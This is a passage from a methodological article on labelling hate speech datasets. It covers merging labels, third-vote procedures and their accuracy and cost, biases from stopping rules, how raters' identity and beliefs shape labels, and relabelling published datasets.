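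The voting data support some of these mergers better than others. The team compared the votes each label received across the 88 tweets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two labels receive votes in the same proportions. "Offensive" and "abusive" scored 0.74, the highest of any pair, while "hateful" and "abusive" scored 0.62 and "aggressive" and "abusive" scored only 0.45. On this measure alone, the team should have merged "hateful" before "aggressive". Its decision to keep "hateful" separate therefore rests mainly on the definition, which is sensible for a dataset meant to help detect hate speech.

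Agreement fell again in the final round, although the smaller share of tweets chosen as likely to be abusive might have been expected to raise it. At least four of five workers agreed on 55.9 per cent of the 80,000 tweets, and three agreed on 36.6 per cent. On the remaining 7.5 per cent or so, no label got more than two votes. A pilot of 300 tweets evidently gives only a rough forecast of agreement.

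Dropping or merging labels this early also loses information. The workers in the final round never saw the labels "offensive", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying", so recovering those distinctions would require labelling the 80,000 tweets again.

### Relabelling types with trained raters

A project that needs the finer types can have a different group of raters label them. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) studied implicit hate speech, which attacks a group through hints, irony or coded language. Three crowd workers first labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. At least two agreed on 95.3 per cent of the tweets, and all three agreed on 45.6 per cent.

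The team then wanted to divide the 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets into six types: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. When crowd workers tried this on three batches of about 200 tweets, they agreed less than 30 per cent of the time. The team therefore hired three research assistants and trained them on seven small batches, resolving their disagreements after each one. The assistants then labelled 150 tweets independently, with a κ of 0.61, and divided the remaining tweets among themselves. Halfway through, they all labelled another 150 tweets and reached 0.55, a drop that could be due to chance.

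Training made the types usable but not highly reliable. A single assistant chose the type for most tweets, and with a κ between 0.55 and 0.61, another assistant would often have chosen differently. A project with more money could have two trained raters label every post and use the fallback where they disagree.

The second stage also changed the parent labels. The assistants could mark a tweet as not hateful, and the team removed those tweets, leaving 4,153 of the 4,909. A trained rater therefore overruled the crowd's majority on about 15 per cent of the tweets. Asking for the type makes a rater reread the post closely, so a project should decide beforehand whether the person who picks the type may also reverse the parent label.

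Even trained raters may not match specialists. In *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), two experts and one trained non-expert labelled 2,030 memes for rude tone and for intolerant content. The experts agreed with each other at a κ of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content, but each expert's agreement with the non-expert was only 0.37 to 0.42. After a joint session, the experts relabelled the memes they had disagreed on, which may partly explain their high agreement.

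### Asking smaller questions

Projects that merge labels assume that fine distinctions cause disagreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026) argues instead that broad words such as "hateful" and "toxic" invite subjective answers, and that naming concrete forms of harm reduces this subjectivity. A project that follows this advice adds questions instead of removing labels.

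Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, tested the idea while preparing MaNeCo, a corpus of comments from a Maltese newspaper. Their scheme never uses the term "hate speech". Raters answer these questions:

1. Is the attitude of the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? Which group, and if it targets an individual, is that because of the person's membership of a group?
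3. How does the comment express the attitude? Raters tick all that apply from derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If there is a suggestion, they also say whether it calls for violence.

The researchers then work out the hate speech label themselves from the raters' answers. A comment counts as hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority group or its members, and contains a suggestion or a threat. Researchers who prefer a broader definition can include insults or stereotypes without asking the raters more questions.

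Two groups of 12 people read the same 15 comments. One group decided directly whether each comment was hate speech, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code, and the other answered the smaller questions. Agreement on the resulting yes-or-no label was 76.8 per cent in the first group (published Fleiss' κ of 0.54) and 84.6 per cent in the second (0.69).

The gain in κ is probably smaller than that, because the paper seems to have swapped its figures for Fleiss' κ and Randolph's κ. It reports Randolph's κ, which always sets chance agreement between two labels at 50 per cent, as 0.48 and 0.58. But agreement of 76.8 and 84.6 per cent gives a Randolph's κ of 0.54 and 0.69, the figures printed for Fleiss' κ. With two labels, Fleiss' κ can't exceed Randolph's κ, so it presumably rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

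Part of the gain may also come from merging labels. Raters agreed well on the attitude and the target, but far less on how the comment expressed the attitude. When one rater ticked "insult" and another "stereotyping", the researchers' rule converted both to "not hate speech", which removed the disagreement. The researchers also picked only fifteen comments, three from each of five kinds, including clear incitement to violence and clearly positive remarks, so the results don't show that the method would work on ordinary data.

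The method does show a project where its raters disagree. If they differ on the target, they may need context, and if they differ on whether a remark is a suggestion, the guidelines need a clearer rule. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a pilot in which raters disagreed substantially when sorting 500 hateful posts into five types, such as stereotype and conspiracy theory. After discussions, the team wrote definitions and decision rules for each type, and by the end of the pilot, agreement exceeded 0.9 on every part of the task. Since the raters had discussed these posts, that figure does not measure reliability.

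### What a project loses with its finer labels

Projects that merge or drop labels start with the rare types, which can be the most serious. In ElSherief and colleagues' data, only 57 of the 4,153 tweets labelled by type were threats, but the team kept the type and looked for more examples. They trained a classifier on the existing labels, ran it on 364,300 unlabelled tweets, and drew 1,800 that it assigned to each of three rare types. They added posts from two other datasets, and assistants labelled all the new examples, which raised the number of threats to 666. The team acknowledges that tweets found by a classifier may be easier than typical ones and that posts from other datasets may contain misleading patterns. The final proportions also can't be used to estimate how common each type is on Twitter.

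Subcategory labels remain useful to people who only want to detect hate, because they show differences in performance that one overall score would hide. When ElSherief and colleagues trained a classifier to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets, it missed 36.3 per cent of the incitement and 29.6 per cent of the white grievance, but only 5.5 per cent of the threats. The figure for threats may be low partly because the team had used a similar classifier to find many of them.

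Finer labels can also improve a classifier that has to make only the broad decision. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes a simple method from image recognition, in which developers train a model on the fine labels and add up its probabilities for them to get the probability of each broad label. Suppose a model gives a post a 20 per cent probability of being a threat, 25 per cent of being an insult, 10 per cent of being a stereotype and 45 per cent of being harmless. "Harmless" is the most likely single label, but the three hate labels add up to 55 per cent. Training on fine labels also teaches a model the features that distinguish each type, and some of these help with the broad decision.

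Herrmann and colleagues tested two image-and-text models on memes that already had a yes-or-no label for hatefulness. Training on that label together with new labels for rude tone and intolerant content gave better results than training on hatefulness alone. These are F1 scores for detecting hateful memes, weighted by how common each label is:

| Training labels | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
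| No training on memes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Hateful or not | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Tone and content | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Models trained on the finer labels alone also did slightly better at detecting hateful memes than models trained on hatefulness itself. They missed fewer harmful memes too, though that comparison is less direct. LLaVA missed 75 per cent of hateful memes when trained to detect hatefulness, and 52 per cent of intolerant memes when trained to detect intolerance. Its false alarms rose from 1 to 9 per cent. The hateful and intolerant labels match on 89 per cent of the memes, so some of the change may come from the different target.

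These results support separating tone from content, but they do not show that a long list of types helps, because the team merged the three kinds of rudeness and nine kinds of intolerance that raters had chosen among into two yes-or-no labels before training. The team kept the detailed types in the published data, where they revealed a gap in the original labels. Only 35 per cent of the 63 memes expressing political intolerance had been labelled hateful, compared with at least 85 per cent for every other kind of intolerance.

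Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) also report good results with finer labels in *It's Not Just Hate*. They gave about 40,000 tweets on immigration six labels, such as insults, discrimination and hostility. Models trained on these tweets scored up to 0.65 on another dataset's test of hate speech detection, while an earlier model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 0.52. The new models also equalled the best earlier result on HateCheck's immigration posts. But the team did not train a model on the same tweets with a single yes-or-no label, so the improvement could come from the larger or more suitable set of tweets as easily as from the finer labels.

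The "hostility" label in that dataset combines four labels that raters had used separately, including dehumanization and serious threats. Each had too few tweets to train on, so the team merged them after the labelling. It published the original labels alongside the merged one, so users can undo the merger. Bianchi and colleagues point out that raters might have answered differently if the guidelines had asked them about hostility directly. A project that intends to use the merged label for new posts should therefore test it on a sample first.

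## Asking new raters for more votes

Instead of discarding a contested post, a project can ask someone else to label it. Many projects start with only two votes per post: Wang and colleagues found that datasets that give each post to only part of the rater pool mostly use two raters. Since two conflicting votes always tie, the usual procedure is:

1. Two raters label every post.
2. If they agree, their label is final.
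3. If they differ, a third rater labels the post and the majority label is final.

A project can also keep collecting votes until one label has a fixed number of them or leads by a fixed margin. Either way, only contested posts get extra votes, which keeps annotation costs low. But nobody looks again at posts on which the first raters made the same mistake.

### Three projects that added votes

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) used the procedure above for OLID, a dataset of 14,100 English tweets described in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Crowd workers decided whether a tweet was offensive, whether the offence had a target, and whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. The team requested a third vote if the first two workers differed on any of these three questions. That happened on about 40 per cent of tweets, so a tweet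 needed about 2.4 votes on average.

The paper reports that no tweet needed more than three votes, which is surprising because about 5,600 tweets went to a third worker. If one worker calls a tweet harmless, another calls it untargeted swearing and a third calls it an insult to an individual, the majority label is "offensive" but the type is still tied. The paper does not explain how the team settled such cases. Its κ of 0.83 for the offensive label comes from 21 tweets that five people labelled in a trial, so it does not show how well the crowd workers agreed.

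Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, describe a different design for HatEval, a set of 19,600 English and Spanish tweets about immigrants and women. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and their most common label counted as one vote. Two experienced raters also labelled every tweet, whether or not the crowd had disagreed. The final label was the majority of these three votes, so the two experienced raters could overrule the crowd if they agreed with each other.

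Three votes cannot tie on whether a tweet is hateful. But raters said whether a tweet was aggressive, and whether it targeted an individual, only if they considered it hateful. If only two of the three did, they could still split on these questions, and the paper does not describe what happened then.

In *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*, Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues had experts label 3,154 tweets for hate speech and other features, including aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes. Four experts worked in pairs, and each pair labeled half of the tweets. If a pair disagreed on any feature, a fifth rater decided the label.

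*Hate Speech Annotation* (Poletto, Stranisci and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the first 1,828 tweets, describes a step that the later paper leaves out. The pairs swapped halves so that the other pair could add a third vote on contested tweets, and only the tweets that were still unsettled went to the fifth rater. Paired raters had disagreed on 47 per cent of tweets, or about 860, and the third vote left about 130 of these unsettled. The remaining disagreements were about aggressiveness and offensiveness, the two features with three possible labels (no, weak and strong).

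If three raters each choose a different one of three labels, a fourth vote must match one of them, so the fifth rater's vote always gave one label the most votes. In the later paper's shorter procedure, the fifth rater could choose "weak" when the pair had chosen "no" and "strong". The paper does not report whether the fifth rater's label then became final.

Asking for a third vote when raters differed on any feature was also expensive. The raters' κ for hate speech alone was 0.54, and 16 per cent of the tweets were finally labelled as hate speech. These figures imply that the pairs disagreed about hate on only about 12 per cent of tweets. A project that needed only the hate label could have collected about a quarter as many third votes.

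### The accuracy and cost of a third vote

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculate how accurate a majority vote is if each rater is independently right with probability p. With three votes on every post, the majority is right when all three raters are right or when exactly two are:

accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

A third vote on contested posts alone gives the same result. The first two raters are both right with probability p². They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the third rater then picks the right label with probability p:

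accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p = p²(3 − 2p)

The two results match because a third vote cannot overturn two votes that agree. The cost falls, because only contested posts get a third vote:

average votes per post = 2 + 2p(1 − p)

If raters are right 80 per cent of the time, asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree makes the final labels 89.6 per cent accurate, with an average of 2.32 votes per post. With 30,000 votes, a project could label about 12,900 posts this way, compared with 10,000 at three votes each. However, the third votes have to wait for the first two, and Founta and colleagues describe balancing the number of raters, their pay and the time needed as one of the main difficulties of crowdsourcing.

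The same calculation works for other stopping rules, again with p = 0.8:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Average votes per post |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 80.0% | 1 |
| Two votes, and a third if they differ | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Three votes on every post | 89.6% | 3 |
| Votes until one label leads by two | 94.1% | 2.94 |
| Votes until one label has three | 94.2% | 3.63 |
| Five votes on every post | 94.2% | 5 |

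Stopping at a lead of two is the most efficient rule here, but it doesn't limit the number of votes a post can take. A post that divides the rater pool evenly takes four votes on average, and about 3 per cent of such posts are still unsettled after ten. A project that uses this rule needs to cap the votes per post and decide how to label posts that are tied at the cap.

Under the third-vote procedure, 10.4 per cent of labels are wrong. The first two raters disagree on 32 per cent of posts, and the third rater is wrong on a fifth of those, which gives 6.4 points. The other 4 points come from posts that both of the first raters labelled wrongly (0.2 × 0.2). These posts don't get a third vote, so even a perfect third rater could raise accuracy only to 96 per cent.

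Extra votes help only if raters are right more than half the time. If raters recognise hate in an unfamiliar dialect 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three recognises it only 35 per cent of the time. Sheng and colleagues also consider raters of unequal skill. If three raters are right 65, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 91 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The choice of rater can therefore matter more than the number of votes.

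### When raters make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that every post is equally hard. So do the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, which used twelve datasets on other subjects and imitated mistakes by flipping correct labels at random. In hate speech, mistakes cluster on certain posts, such as coded insults.

In two hypothetical projects, raters are right 80 per cent of the time on average. In project A, all posts are equally hard. In project B, raters are right 95 per cent of the time on four fifths of the posts and 20 per cent of the time on the rest.

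| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Contested posts | 32% | 14% |
| Votes per post | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Accuracy of final labels | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Errors on agreed posts | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Errors on contested posts | 6.4% | 5.5% |

The third vote raises Project B's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and 70 per cent of its remaining errors are in posts that no third rater sees. Project B still looks better on the two figures a project can observe, the share of contested posts and the number of votes.

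Project B would also overestimate its raters if it worked out their accuracy from how often they disagree. If d is the share of contested posts, solving d = 2p(1 − p) gives:

p = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For d = 0.14, this comes to 92 per cent, when the true figure is 80.

Raters also make the same mistakes if they can see each other's votes. Suppose that in project A the second rater sees the first rater's label and copies it a quarter of the time. The share of contested posts falls from 32 to 24 per cent, but the share on which both raters are wrong rises from 4 to 8 per cent, and final accuracy drops to 87.2 per cent.

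None of the papers on OLID, HatEval or the Italian corpus reports whether the added raters could see earlier votes. Sanguinetti and colleagues call their fifth rater "independent", which may only mean that this person belonged to neither pair. In HatEval, an expert who simply accepted the crowd's label would have settled the tweet's final label alone, because the crowd's label and one expert's vote made a majority.

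Seeing one vote each way can influence a third rater even though there is no majority to copy. The rater would know that the post is difficult, might side with the colleague they trust more, and might feel obliged to choose one of the two labels already given. Hiding the votes prevents most of these effects. Mixing contested posts with agreed ones also keeps the rater from knowing which ones are contested.

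Small crowds also make extra votes less independent. When Sanguinetti and colleagues had another 2,855 tweets labelled on a crowdsourcing platform, five people did more than 90 per cent of the work. In such a case, the third vote on most contested posts comes from the same few people as the first two.

### Posts without a right answer

On many contested posts there is no right label for the raters to find, only a share of the pool that would call the post hateful. If that share is 40 per cent, the third-vote procedure labels the post hateful with probability:

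0.4² × (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.352

The procedure labels the post hateful about 35 per cent of the time. If the project ran it twice with new raters from the same pool, the two labels would differ 46 per cent of the time (2 × 0.352 × 0.648). With a single vote per post they would differ 48 per cent of the time, so the extra votes hardly make the label more repeatable. For two runs to match on 90 per cent of such posts, each post would need more than 60 votes.

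A dataset also contains many clear posts, on which extra votes do help. This hypothetical set of 1,000 posts has about as much disagreement as the running example:

| Posts | Share of the pool that says "hate" | Labels that differ between two single raters | Labels that differ between two runs of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 31 | 2 |
| 100 | 90% | 18 | 5 |
| 100 | 40% | 48 | 46 |
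| **1,000** | | **97** | **53** |

The third vote removes most of the chance variation on clear posts and almost none on divisive ones. Agreement (κ) rises from 0.61 between single raters to 0.77 between two complete runs.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, use that term for the chance-corrected agreement between repeated runs of the whole labelling procedure. They argue that projects should report it alongside ordinary agreement between raters, because dataset users rely on the final labels, not individual votes. To demonstrate it, they had crowd workers redo a well-known word similarity test twice, with 13 ratings per run for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings from the two runs agreed at an α of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings agreed at 0.940.

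For averages, a formula from 1910 predicts the reliability of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.574 and 13 votes per item, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.946, close to the measured value. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no labels. They also simulate new runs by drawing repeatedly from the existing votes, but this usually needs about 20 votes per item, far more than a third-vote procedure collects. A hate speech project therefore has to repeat the labelling, though a random sample of a few hundred posts would be enough for an estimate.

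A project should ask new raters for more votes early, while it still has the posts. Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020), in *In Data We Trust*, tried to retrieve the 80,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues had published as ID numbers, but only 18,943 were still available.

### The bias from choosing which posts get more votes

Pooling the votes distorts the figures when contested posts have more votes than others. In the running example, 340 of the 2,000 original votes (17 per cent) are for "hate". If the 100 contested posts each get a third vote and half of those votes are for "hate", the share rises to 390 of 2,100, or 18.6 per cent. Krippendorff's α rises from 0.65 to 0.69, although the original raters agree no more than before. A project can avoid both effects by recording the order of the votes and calculating these figures from the first two on each post.

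*Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime* (Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset in which the number of votes per message varied for no clear reason. Volunteers had given 9,291 labels to 5,672 Spanish messages about racism, and about 59 per cent of the messages had only one label. Agreement fell as the number of raters per message rose, partly because there can be no disagreement on a message with only one rater.

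The team gave more weight to labels that were based on more votes. A classifier trained on the weighted labels reached an average F1 of 0.868, compared with 0.848 for one trained on the individual votes. Half of that average comes from a test on only 59 messages, so the gain is uncertain.

A more serious bias arises when a project stops collecting votes as soon as it gets the label it wants. Hateful posts are scarce, so a team may be tempted to ask for another opinion whenever a promising post comes back as "not hate". This is the chance that a post ends up labelled hateful under three rules:

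| Share of the pool that says "hate" | Majority of five votes | Stop if "hate" leads after three votes, otherwise collect two more | Keep asking until "hate" leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| 40% | 32% | 42% | 67% |

The raters in the table all voted honestly, and the bias comes entirely from the decision about when to stop asking for votes. A project can avoid it by fixing the stopping rule before labelling starts and applying it the same way to both labels.

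Rechecking only one kind of post leaves some errors uncorrected. In Tonneau and colleagues' project, the first author's final review covered only tweets with at least one vote for hate. It could remove false alarms but could not find hateful tweets that all three raters had missed.

A project can audit the posts its raters agreed on by collecting extra votes on a random sample of them. Sheng and colleagues found that giving extra votes to carefully chosen items generally works better than spreading them evenly, so most of the extra votes can still go to contested posts and a small share to the audit. The project should sample each label separately, because a sample drawn from all agreed posts would contain few hateful ones.

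In the running example, the raters agreed that 120 posts were hateful and 780 were not. The project could recheck all 120 and a random 200 of the 780. If it found 4 hateful posts among the 200, it could expect about 16 among the 780, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 39. If it found none, the 780 would probably include no more than about 12.

One new vote per audited post is not enough. If raters are right 80 per cent of the time, a third vote would contradict about 24 per cent of the labels that two raters agreed on, although only 6 per cent of those labels are wrong. Several new votes on each audited post would separate errors in the original labels from mistakes by the new raters. But if the auditors come from the same pool, they will mostly miss whatever the whole pool fails to recognise.

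## How the choice of new raters changes the labels

A project can settle a contested post with an extra vote from the same rater pool, and the label will still represent that pool's opinion. Bringing in different people, such as experts or members of the group the post attacks, changes whose opinion the label represents.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a rater pool belong to the group that a post targets. Members of the group call the post hateful with probability 0.9, and everyone else does so with probability 0.2. A rater drawn at random calls it hateful with probability:

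0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

Three raters from the pool would label the post hateful 18 per cent of the time, by the same formula as for any third vote. If contested posts go to a third rater from the targeted group instead, the chance is:

0.27² + 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.43

The effect can also run the other way. Take a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Suppose that 10 per cent of the group would call this post hateful, and 50 per cent of everyone else:

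| Who votes | Veiled insult | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters from the pool | 18% | 44% |
| Two from the pool, then a group member if they differ | 43% | 26% |
| Three group members | 97% | 3% |

The middle row represents neither the pool's opinion nor the group's. The first two raters agree that the veiled insult is harmless 53 per cent of the time, and in those cases the project never asks a group member. If the final label is supposed to represent the group's view, group members also have to vote on the posts where the first two raters agree.

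### Experts and crowd workers

In a 2016 study of tweets, Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), the crowd workers were more likely than the activists to label tweets racist or sexist. A project that sent its contested posts to such activists would therefore probably label fewer posts hateful than one that sent them to additional crowd workers.

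The activists may still be wrong. Goyal and colleagues also cite 2019 tests by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in which a classifier trained on expert labels marked tweets in language typical of Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language typical of white users.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, measured how closely 109 American crowd workers matched expert labels for misogyny. The experts, two researchers and a specialist in media and anti-discrimination law, had labelled 50 of 140 tweets as hate speech. Each worker judged whether 15 tweets were hate speech. Left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70.3 per cent of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6 per cent and centrist workers on 57.5 per cent. Assuming the same mix of tweets, a worker who labelled none of them as hate speech would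 have matched the experts on about 64 per cent. Only the left-leaning workers did better than that, by about six percentage points.

The question format changed the labels more than the workers' politics did. In a second round, the same workers labelled 15 other tweets, choosing between "not hate speech" and five kinds of hate speech. The share of tweets labelled as hate rose from 28.9 to 45.4 per cent among left-leaning workers and from 41.5 to 68.1 per cent among right-leaning workers. The second round always followed the first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the rise. If a project changes its raters and its form at the same time, it cannot tell which change affected the labels.

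### Raters' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). Conservatives also gave these posts lower ratings, and people who thought hate speech was harmful gave them higher ratings.

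The raters' racist beliefs account for about 26 per cent of the variation in how offensive they found the prejudiced posts, and their race for about 1 per cent. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants 3.59. Part of the 26 per cent arises because the scale for racist beliefs measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and some of the posts deny it too.

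Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. This complicates the advice to recruit raters who know a dialect, because a project that used race as a stand-in for that knowledge might see no change in its labels. In a second study, 173 people labelled 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. The links between raters' racist beliefs and their labels were weaker in this study, but still present for the prejudiced posts. Conservatives also rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

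In the misogyny study, right-leaning workers labelled more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers did. Workers who scored higher for benevolent sexism, a protective and idealizing attitude to women, also labelled more tweets as hate speech (correlation 0.48). Whether conservative raters label more or fewer posts as hate speech depends on the target and the kind of post, so no single correction for a pool's politics will work.

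Clear instructions probably reduce these effects. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine crowd workers, and several followed the requester's definition even when they disagreed with it, because otherwise they would not get paid. One said they would use their own definition of hate speech only if the instructions did not give one. Sap and colleagues asked raters for their personal opinions, so their results apply best to projects with descriptive guidelines.

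### Raters from the targeted group

Goyal and colleagues ran the largest direct test of how raters' identity affects labels. They used 25,500 comments from news sites; a third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people. Three pools of Americans each rated every comment five times. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was made up of people who were neither.

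The pools differed very little on average. Control raters' odds of labelling a comment an identity attack were 0.91 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.94 times those of African American raters. If LGBTQ raters had seen such attacks in 10 per cent of comments, control raters would have seen them in about 9 per cent. The gap was wider for threats (0.82 and 0.71), but African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to label a comment an insult.

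The differences on individual comments were larger than these small averages and went in both directions. On about 12 per cent of comments, the average toxicity rating of a specialized pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of this is chance. If ratings of a comment vary with a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two groups of five people from the same pool will differ by at least one point about 11 per cent of the time. A second control pool would have shown how much of the 12 per cent was due to identity. The recruiting company had tested all the candidates on the same 50 practice questions and explained their mistakes, which probably made the pools more alike.

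In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied whether members of the same community agree with each other. They recruited 21 people through organizations for Black, LGBTQ and female AI researchers to label 100 posts for each of three slurs that parts of their communities have reclaimed. Raters decided whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then that its author did not. When raters assumed the author was a member, agreement (α) was only 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the slur. When they assumed the author was an outsider, it was 0.24 and 0.25 for two slurs and −0.06 for the third.

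These values are no higher than the ones Ross and colleagues got from people they had not selected by identity. Some of the disagreement probably came from missing context and instructions, since the raters saw only the text and received no training. Members of a group who know what a word means can still need to know who wrote it and to whom. One post, for example, divided two raters because only one thought it was about a pop star.

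With this much disagreement inside a group, a single member is a poor tiebreaker, because another member might well have chosen the other label.

Recruiting members of small groups is also slow. Chance and colleagues kept registration open for about six months and received 54 sign-ups, but only 21 people finished. Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict the missing ratings instead. Their model first predicts which group a comment targets, then uses raters' survey answers about themselves to estimate how that group's members would rate it from 0 to 4. Its average error on the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the raters.

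Given only a rater's race, opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and social media use, the model predicted individual ratings about as well as with full demographic details. It was less good at identifying which groups a comment targeted, naming exactly the right ones in 58 per cent of 100 comments. Fleisig and colleagues warn against replacing a group's votes with predictions, but suggest using the predictions to find posts to show the group's members. This would help with posts that the first raters wrongly agreed were harmless, which never go to a tiebreaker.

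### Dividing raters by how they vote

A project that doesn't know who its raters are can group them by their votes. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, tried every division of a dataset's raters into two groups and kept the one with the highest average polarization, a score based on how agreement inside the groups compares with agreement overall. They did this for the tweets from Waseem's study, separately for sexism and racism, and for a set of Italian tweets about LGBT people labelled by five volunteers.

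| Label | κ, all raters | κ, group 1 | κ, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Racist | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Homophobic | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If each group shared a point of view, agreement within each group should be clearly higher than agreement among all the raters. It was higher in both groups only for homophobia, and only slightly. Five raters can be divided into two groups in 15 ways, and the most polarized division would look somewhat polarized even if everyone had voted at random.

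The division changed what classifiers learned. A classifier trained on the second group's labels found 91 per cent of the sexist tweets, compared with 71 per cent for one trained on the majority labels of all raters. Its sexism predictions were correct less often, 72 per cent of the time compared with 81 per cent. A combined classifier that flagged a tweet if either group's classifier did found 94 per cent, but only 67 per cent of its predictions were correct. This resembles a rule that labels a tweet as hate if one rater votes for it. The racism results are too uncertain to interpret, since the dataset had only 100 racist tweets.

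A project could use such groups to pick a third rater who tends to vote differently from the first two. But it cannot tell from the votes alone whether the groups differ in culture, in strictness or in how carefully they read.

### Relevant knowledge or a chosen answer

The main argument for asking members of the targeted group is that their judgement should count because hateful posts affect them, and that they are more likely to recognise what a post alludes to. Fleisig and colleagues make both points.

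The objection is that if a project knows how a group tends to vote, it chooses the label when it chooses the group. In the example above, the veiled insult's chance of a hate label rises from 18 to 97 per cent without any change to the post or the rules. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that requesters can bring their own biases to the selection, and Sap and colleagues note that the makers of some hate speech datasets picked crowd workers for their liberal views.

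Whether the objection holds depends on why the group votes differently. If its members know something that the other raters don't, the project can tell the others and see whether they change their minds. In the 2019 experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, telling raters the probable dialect of tweets in African American English lowered the tweets' offensiveness ratings. Labels that change like this were made without relevant information, and the group's knowledge corrects them. If informed raters still disagree with the group, the two sides have different thresholds for hate speech, and the project is deciding whose threshold to use.

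In a project with prescriptive guidelines, the written rule should set the threshold for hate speech, and group members are most useful for explaining what a post means before anyone applies the rule. A dataset of what a group's members themselves find hateful needs their votes on every post, and its documentation should state that the labels represent their opinion. Both kinds of project should choose the raters before seeing any votes, and use them for posts that might be wrongly flagged as well as posts that might be missed.

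Projects cannot always recruit raters from the group a post targets. Some posts set one group against another, and either could be considered the target. In countries that persecute a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to a research project.

### Relabelling published datasets

New raters can also relabel an existing dataset. Comparing the old and new labels shows how much they depend on who made them, but most such studies change other things besides the raters.

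Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, relabelled random samples of 100 posts from existing datasets. In a sample from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 60 posts were labelled offensive in the published data. Three of the researchers labelled the same posts and counted 51 as offensive when they allowed for contexts in which the words could be harmless, and 46 when they imagined that a member of the mentioned group had written the post. The published count includes posts that the original raters had marked only as possibly offensive, so the researchers' stricter standard explains part of the gap. In a sample from a large set of online comments, the number fell from 9 to 6 under both conditions.

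*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a more thorough revision, in which three new raters relabelled a hate speech dataset using the United Nations' definition. When they disagreed, they looked up information about the tweet's author and discussed the tweet until they reached a consensus. The raters, definition, context and way of settling disagreements all changed at once, so a changed label cannot be attributed to any one of them.

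*Digital Guardians* (2025) used GPT-4o to select labels for review. The model's labels differed from the existing ones on 314 comments in a test set of about 1,600 from German online newspapers. Three people relabelled those 314 comments without seeing the existing labels, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on about 64 per cent of them. The share of hate speech in the test set rose from 20.7 to 25.2 per cent.

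Some of those 200 or so changes surely corrected mistakes, but many of the comments were probably divisive, and a new panel often reverses the label of a divisive post even when nobody made a mistake. The design has no comparison group, such as a random sample of labels that the model agreed with. The design also favours the model. If the 314 labels were all of its disagreements, GPT-4o matched about 80 per cent of the test set before the revision and 93 per cent afterwards. A test set revised this way should not be used to compare GPT-4o with other systems.

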